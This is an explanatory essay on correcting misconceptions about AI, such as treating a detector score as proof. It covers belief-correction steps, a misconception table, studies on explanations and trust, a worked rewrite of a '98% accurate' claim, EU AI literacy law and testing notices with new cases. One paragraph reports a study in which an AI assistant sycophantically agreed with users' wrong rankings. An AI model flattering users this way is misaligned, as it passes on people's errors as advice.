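A marketer who has shown that a magic phrase does nothing still has to convince the colleagues who use it. A university that wants staff to stop treating a detector score as proof has the same problem, as does an editor who wants reporters to check a chatbot's quotations. An explanation may leave readers' beliefs unchanged or lead them to the opposite mistake. For example, teachers who learn only that detectors make errors may decide that detectors are worthless and trust their own judgment, which for most people is less accurate.

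The work has six steps, shown here for the belief that an AI detector is a kind of plagiarism checker:

1. Find the belief behind the decision. A question about how detectors work may produce a careful answer that has little to do with what the person does, so it is better to ask what they did about the last flagged essay. A teacher who went looking for "the source" was thinking of a plagiarism checker.
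2. Say what the belief gets right. The two products look alike on screen, and both examine the student's text.
3. Name the distinction it misses. A plagiarism checker finds a matching document, while a detector makes an estimate from the wording alone.
4. State what to do differently. "Ask to see notes and drafts before you decide" tells a teacher what to do. "Use with caution" doesn't, because most teachers think they are cautious already.
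5. Test the explanation on some of the people who will read it, using cases it doesn't mention.
6. Date it, and name the product and version. CELT points out that a detector's effectiveness can change in much less than a semester as companies update their models.

### Lin's six misconceptions

For beliefs about language models, Lin offers a worksheet for the second, third and fourth steps. It sorts common beliefs into six misconceptions. This is a version in plainer words:

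| Belief | What is true in it | What it confuses | Resulting mistake | Question to ask | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | The main training teaches a model to predict the next token | The training goal and the finished product | Dismissing what a product can do with tools | How does it behave when it can use tools and react to the results? | Say which product, tools and settings a claim is about |
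| "It's the average of the internet" | Training teaches a range of likely continuations | The whole range and one sample from it | Thinking bland text is inevitable | What happens with other prompts and settings? | Vary them, and report which ones were used |
| "It only memorises" | Models sometimes reproduce text word for word | Weights, context and stored files | Treating all output as copied | Is this passage really word for word from the training text? | Check for copying where it would do harm |
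| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | Weights stay fixed, context is limited, and products may store more | Weights, context and stored files | Trusting it to learn from chats, or assuming it keeps nothing | Where does this product store information, and how does it reuse it? | Set a separate rule for each kind of storage |
| "Its manners are a removable filter" | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and filters outside the model | Thinking anyone can undo the training at no cost | What changes without the extra training, if the filters stay the same? | Test the extra training for side effects |
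| "It thinks like us", or "understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task and having intentions | Treating it as a person, or ignoring what it can do | Which tasks does it do reliably? | Describe what it does, not what it wants |

In the fifth row, the truth in the belief comes from Lin's discussion, because the published table has the correction in that column.

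The fourth row is a useful example because people hold the belief in two opposite forms. Suppose a reporter wants to paste an interview transcript into a chatbot. One colleague says never to do it, because the AI learns everything people type and could repeat it to a stranger. Another says it's safe, because every new chat starts from nothing. The first is right that a company may keep conversations and use them to train later models, and the second is right that the model's weights don't change during a chat. But both treat memory as one thing, when a transcript could be in the model's weights, the chat's context or the company's stored records.

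The first colleague's mistake leads a newsroom to ban harmless uses, while the second's leads someone to hand a confidential source's words to an outside company. Lin's question for both is where this product keeps information, who can read it, for how long, and whether the company trains on it. With the answers, an editor can write a rule (the contract terms here are invented):

> Don't paste unpublished interviews into a personal chatbot account, because the company may keep them and train later models on them. You may use the newsroom account, except for interviews with confidential sources. Our contract says the company deletes chats after 30 days and doesn't train on them. We checked this on 1 December 2026.

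Lin also objects to the American Psychological Association's policy for authors, which warns that the organisation running a chatbot "will likely have access" to anything an author enters. Lin argues that this treats products with very different storage rules as if they were the same. The objection is fair, but the warning is a sensible default for someone who hasn't read a product's terms, and a slightly overcautious rule may do less harm than one that busy people misapply.

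Lin's scheme is a conceptual proposal that Lin did not test on readers. Experiments are needed to show whether reading such corrections changes people's minds or their decisions.

### Changing beliefs and changing decisions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports the most relevant experiment on describing AI in general terms. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge either watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The machine and tool videos barely changed the ratings, but people who saw no video averaged only 2.44, so there wasn't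 much to correct.

Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47). An explanation can therefore make readers more confident whether or not it makes them more accurate.

In August 2025 the researchers tested whether the videos also changed what people do. They gave 604 new participants eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75 per cent of the time whichever video they had seen. The groups differed only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had seen the machine video agreed with those answers 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent across all groups. A short explanation of how the chatbot works may make people a little more alert to visible flaws, but it did not reduce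 their agreement with fluent, consistent answers that were wrong.

Refuting a specific belief can greatly reduce how strongly people say they hold it. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people discussed common misconceptions about money with a chatbot. When researchers instructed the chatbot to correct the misconception, participants' belief in it fell by about 49 points more than in a comparison group, and the correction worked best on those who held it most firmly. Without that instruction, a conversation could entrench the misconception. A writer who only "explores both sides" of a false belief about AI may also entrench it. The 49-point figure doesn't show whether participants changed what they did with their savings.

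*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a study of refuting myths about psychology, suggests why each belief may need its own correction. Conspiracy theories are connected, so doubt about one can spread to the others, but ordinary misconceptions may be largely unrelated. Beliefs about AI are probably more like ordinary misconceptions. A teacher who learns that an AI detector can't show a source for the text it flags may still think a chatbot can recognise its own essays.

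Hands-on lessons also change how people explain AI. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained small language models and explained, before and after the training, why such models produce false or strange text. Misconceptions such as "it searches the web" fell from 37 mentions to 10 in 162 pairs of answers. The students understood the model better, but many chatbots do search the web, so a lesson that covers only the model could replace one wrong belief about ChatGPT with another.

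How well people think they understand AI is a poor measure of whether an explanation succeeded. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a model in training. They rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about AI's limitations.

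Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, measured behaviour instead. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts. The pupils didn't know that half of those prompts left out important information. The 76 who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for 40 pupils who had not. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. Their final scores were modestly higher.

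Pupils' accounts of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict any of this. The result is limited because the school assigned whole classes by timetable and nobody checked whether the habits lasted. But of all these studies, this one comes closest to what a staff training session would need to achieve. It worked by giving pupils practice with feedback, which also helps people learn to recognise AI text.

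Training can also improve behaviour without removing errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to complete ranking tasks alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after a lesson on prompting. The assistant tended to agree with whatever the person already thought. After the lesson it copied people's wrong rankings less often, but their mistakes still carried over into its advice. The researchers concluded that teaching users may not be enough.

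### Counts instead of percentages

Most public explanations of a detector include a percentage, and the evidence suggests that the figure itself can increase people's trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) asked people to spot deceptive texts with help from software that was right 87 per cent of the time, but varied the accuracy it claimed for the software. People trusted the software's predictions more when they saw a figure than when they saw none, even if the figure was 50 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. When the researchers also explained the 50 per cent as a frequency, the extra trust disappeared.

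In this experiment, which measured decisions, people who saw the frequency explanation made about 7 per cent fewer correct judgements than those who saw only "50 per cent", because they ignored software that was usually right. Understating a good detector's accuracy can lead to wrong decisions, as can overstating a bad one's.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) also measured decisions. Participants judged whether people were lying, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. Only some groups learned how accurate the AI was. Without that information, following the AI could leave people less accurate than they had been alone. Those who knew the accuracy relied on the AI less and avoided this loss. With the most accurate AI, knowing the accuracy made no clear difference.

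Readers still can't tell from an accuracy figure how often a flag is right, and even experts get this wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of breast cancer screening. In the example, 1 per cent of women have cancer, and the test finds 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Physicians often take the 80 per cent as the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. So 8 of the 107 positive results are right, or about 7 per cent.

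*Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), which studied the error among students learning to build classifiers, calls such counts a known way to reduce it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* adds that readers of counts must still do some mental arithmetic. The writer should therefore do it for them.

### Rewriting "98% accurate"

If a school buys a detector advertised as "98% accurate", a teacher will probably read this as a 98 per cent chance that a flagged student cheated. Before correcting this, the writer of a staff notice has to find out what the figure measures. If the vendor tested 1,000 human essays and 1,000 AI-written ones and the detector got 1,960 right, the 40 mistakes could all be false accusations, which is 4 per cent of the human essays, or they could all be missed AI essays. And where 98 essays in 100 are human-written, a program that never flagged anything would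 be 98 per cent accurate.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the exam-style scores that companies publish for their models, and suggests plain reports of how a system will behave. For a detector, the writer needs the vendor's answers to a few questions: which version was tested, when, on whose writing, how many human texts it flagged and how many AI texts it missed. With invented answers, the notice might read:

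> The software has flagged this essay as probably AI-written, but it may be wrong. When the maker tested version 4 in March 2026, it wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 essays that American university students wrote before 2022, and it missed 30 of 1,000 essays written entirely by chatbots. We know of no test on essays by school pupils or people still learning English, or on essays that a student wrote and a chatbot corrected. Last term the software flagged 60 of our 1,000 essays. If it did as well here as in the maker's test, about 50 of those flags were right and 10 were wrong. A flag cannot show which 10 were wrong, how a student used AI, or whether that broke your rules for the task. Before you decide anything, ask the student how they wrote the essay and which tools they used, and look at any notes or drafts. Do not lower a mark or report a student because of a flag alone. We wrote this notice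 on 5 December 2026 for version 4. If your screen shows another version, ask the deputy head for a new notice.

The explanation no longer gives the 98 per cent figure, but it still describes the test behind it. Both kinds of error are given out of the same total, so a teacher can compare them. The third paragraph matters most, because "10 of 1,000" on its own could lead readers to conclude that a flag is 99 per cent certain. Giving the 50 as well as the 10 should keep them from concluding that flags mean nothing.

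The notice leaves out how detectors work. A teacher who wants to know about predictable wording can follow a link, but the decision doesn't depend on that information.

If the vendor won't answer, the school should write in its notice to teachers, "The maker has not told us how often this software flags human writing." It should then reconsider whether to pay for the software.

### Where to put the explanation

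The same explanation can appear beside the score, in a staff policy, in a training session or in a news story, and it serves a different purpose in each.

| Form | What it can achieve | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beside a score | Reaches the teacher at the moment of decision | Has room for one or two points, and people stop noticing it |
| Staff policy | Forbids a step, such as reporting a student because of a flag alone | Changes little if nobody reads or enforces it |
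| Training session | Gives people practice and corrects their mistakes | Takes time, misses absent staff and may fade |
| News explainer | Reaches parents, students and people with no employer to train them | Can't control what readers do, and stays online when it is out of date |

The long notice needs a one-line version to fit beside the score, such as "About 10 of last term's 60 flags were probably wrong. Talk to the student before you decide." Readers will still be inclined to trust the score. CELT warns of quantification bias, the habit of treating anything with a number as objective.

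Good advice can also leave out facts that people need to use it. Fresno State's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection Pilot*, a staff page for 2025–26, tells instructors to treat a report as "a starting point, not a conclusion", consider the student's earlier work and talk with the student. It says that false positives are possible but gives no rate, so an instructor can't tell whether to expect one wrong flag in a career or one a week. The university had switched the detector on for every course that used Turnitin, so instructors could see scores without reading the page.

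The advisory from Mount Royal University does much better on this point. It covers both kinds of error and gives the researchers, the year and the number of detectors for most of its figures. But most of the tests date from 2023 and 2024, and several results are for other products. One test of 16 detectors found false positive rates from 0 to 31 per cent, and the advisory notes that Turnitin did better than most. The advisory leaves out newer tests in which the best commercial products hardly ever flagged unaided human writing. A reader who thought a score was proof could easily come away thinking that detectors don't work. The advisory's other reasons for avoiding detectors, such as that students can't inspect the evidence, would hold even if the error rates were tiny.

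The main danger in a news story is that other people will copy a sentence without its context. For three years, people repeated the finding that detectors flagged 61 per cent of essays by non-native English writers, often without giving its date. A writer can reduce this risk by putting the year and the kind of product in the same sentence as the number, because few people who copy a figure go back to the next paragraph.

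### When rules and design do more

There is a good case for putting less effort into teaching people and more into changing what the system around them lets them do. Automation bias can affect even people who know a detector's limits, and the videos about language models changed some beliefs but left most decisions unchanged.

Lin describes two medical trials of AI-assisted diagnosis. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than doctors with ordinary resources, a gap that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources. A later trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the AI assessed each one independently before the AI combined the two assessments. Doctors scored 82 to 85 per cent this way, compared with 75 per cent with ordinary resources. The trials show that procedure affects how much people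 gain from an accurate AI, but not that it helps people resist an inaccurate one.

A school could apply the same idea by having its software hide the detector's score until the teacher has recorded a mark and any concerns. Its misconduct form could also reject reports that list no evidence beyond that score. Turnitin already does something similar by showing an asterisk instead of a low score.

A written rule without that kind of support may achieve little. Instructors at Washington State University, for example, brought cases based on a detector alone despite the rule against them. Lin cites an analysis of scientific journals, about 70 per cent of which had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring authors to disclose AI use. Disclosure remained rare, AI-assisted writing kept rising, and its rate did not differ detectably between journals with and without policies.

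Explanation still matters, because the people who design the form and write the rule hold folk theories too. The publishers' policies that Lin criticises came from people whose job is to think about research standards. A head teacher who believes that a score of 40 means innocence and 60 means guilt will build that belief into the software. So an organisation with time to explain detectors properly to only a few people might start with those who choose and configure them.

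### The EU's duty on AI literacy

European law on AI literacy has shifted from requiring results towards requiring effort. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has obliged organisations that provide or use AI systems to attend to their staff's AI literacy. At first they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the article, and organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

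The regulation explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Commission first proposed dropping the direct duty altogether and leaving governments to encourage AI literacy, but the European Parliament rejected that proposal.

Enforcement of Article 4 looks light. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act lists no fine for breaching it, although national authorities have other powers. Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* gave 3 August 2026 as the date those authorities would start supervising the duty.

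The law gives little guidance on which measures work. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the change, warned that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. Its *AI talent, skills and literacy* page describes a collection of more than 40 initiatives, but the Commission gathered them by surveying organisations about their own practices, so they are better evidence of what organisations do than of what changes decisions. A European university that emails its staff a leaflet about detectors may have taken a measure, but it will have to test the staff to learn whether they understood the leaflet.

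### Testing with new cases

Asking readers whether an explanation was clear mostly shows whether they liked it, and asking them to repeat it tests memory. A better test describes a situation that the explanation doesn't mention and asks what the system will do. The cases have to be ones where a wrong belief gives a different answer from the right one, since people can often predict a system well from a mistaken theory. These five would suit the notice above:

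| New case | Good answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A year group writes 300 essays by hand under supervision. The school types them up and runs them through the detector. How many flags should it expect? | About three, all wrong | "None" means the reader still thinks a flag always means AI |
| Another year group hands in 200 homework essays, and the detector flags 60. Are most of the flags wrong? | No. Only one or two are, if the maker's error rates hold for these students | "Yes" means the reader now thinks detectors don't work |
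| A student writes an essay in Polish and a chatbot translates it. Could the detector flag it, and would that show the ideas weren't hers? | It could, and it wouldn't | The reader thinks the detector judges ideas, or that it judges honesty |
| A student rewords a chatbot's essay and gets a low score. Does this clear him? | No | The reader treats a low score as proof of innocence |
| The maker replaces version 4 with version 5. How many human essays in 1,000 will it flag? | The school doesn't know yet | "Ten" means the reader thinks the error rate is permanent |

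The second case checks for overcorrection, which a test made up only of false accusations would miss. A sixth question should ask what the reader would do if the detector flagged an essay but the student denied using AI and had kept no drafts. A reader who gets all five predictions right but would report the student has missed the most important part of the notice.

If five or six teachers answer aloud, one at a time, the writer can find and fix most of the confusing sentences before testing the notice on a larger group. To find out whether it works better than the old "98% accurate" version, the school can give each version to a randomly chosen half of that group and compare the answers. With 20 teachers in each half, the school can reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a rise from 30 to about 73 per cent correct. With 50 in each half, it could detect a rise from 30 to about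 57 per cent.

Each teacher should also rate their confidence in every answer, since the videos about language models raised confidence regardless of their content. If the new notice makes people surer of wrong answers, it needs rewriting. The school should repeat the questions a month later, with different numbers, to see how much of the notice's effect has lasted. It should also run the test again when it replaces version 4, because staff who remember the old notice well may be the last to realize that its figures no longer apply.
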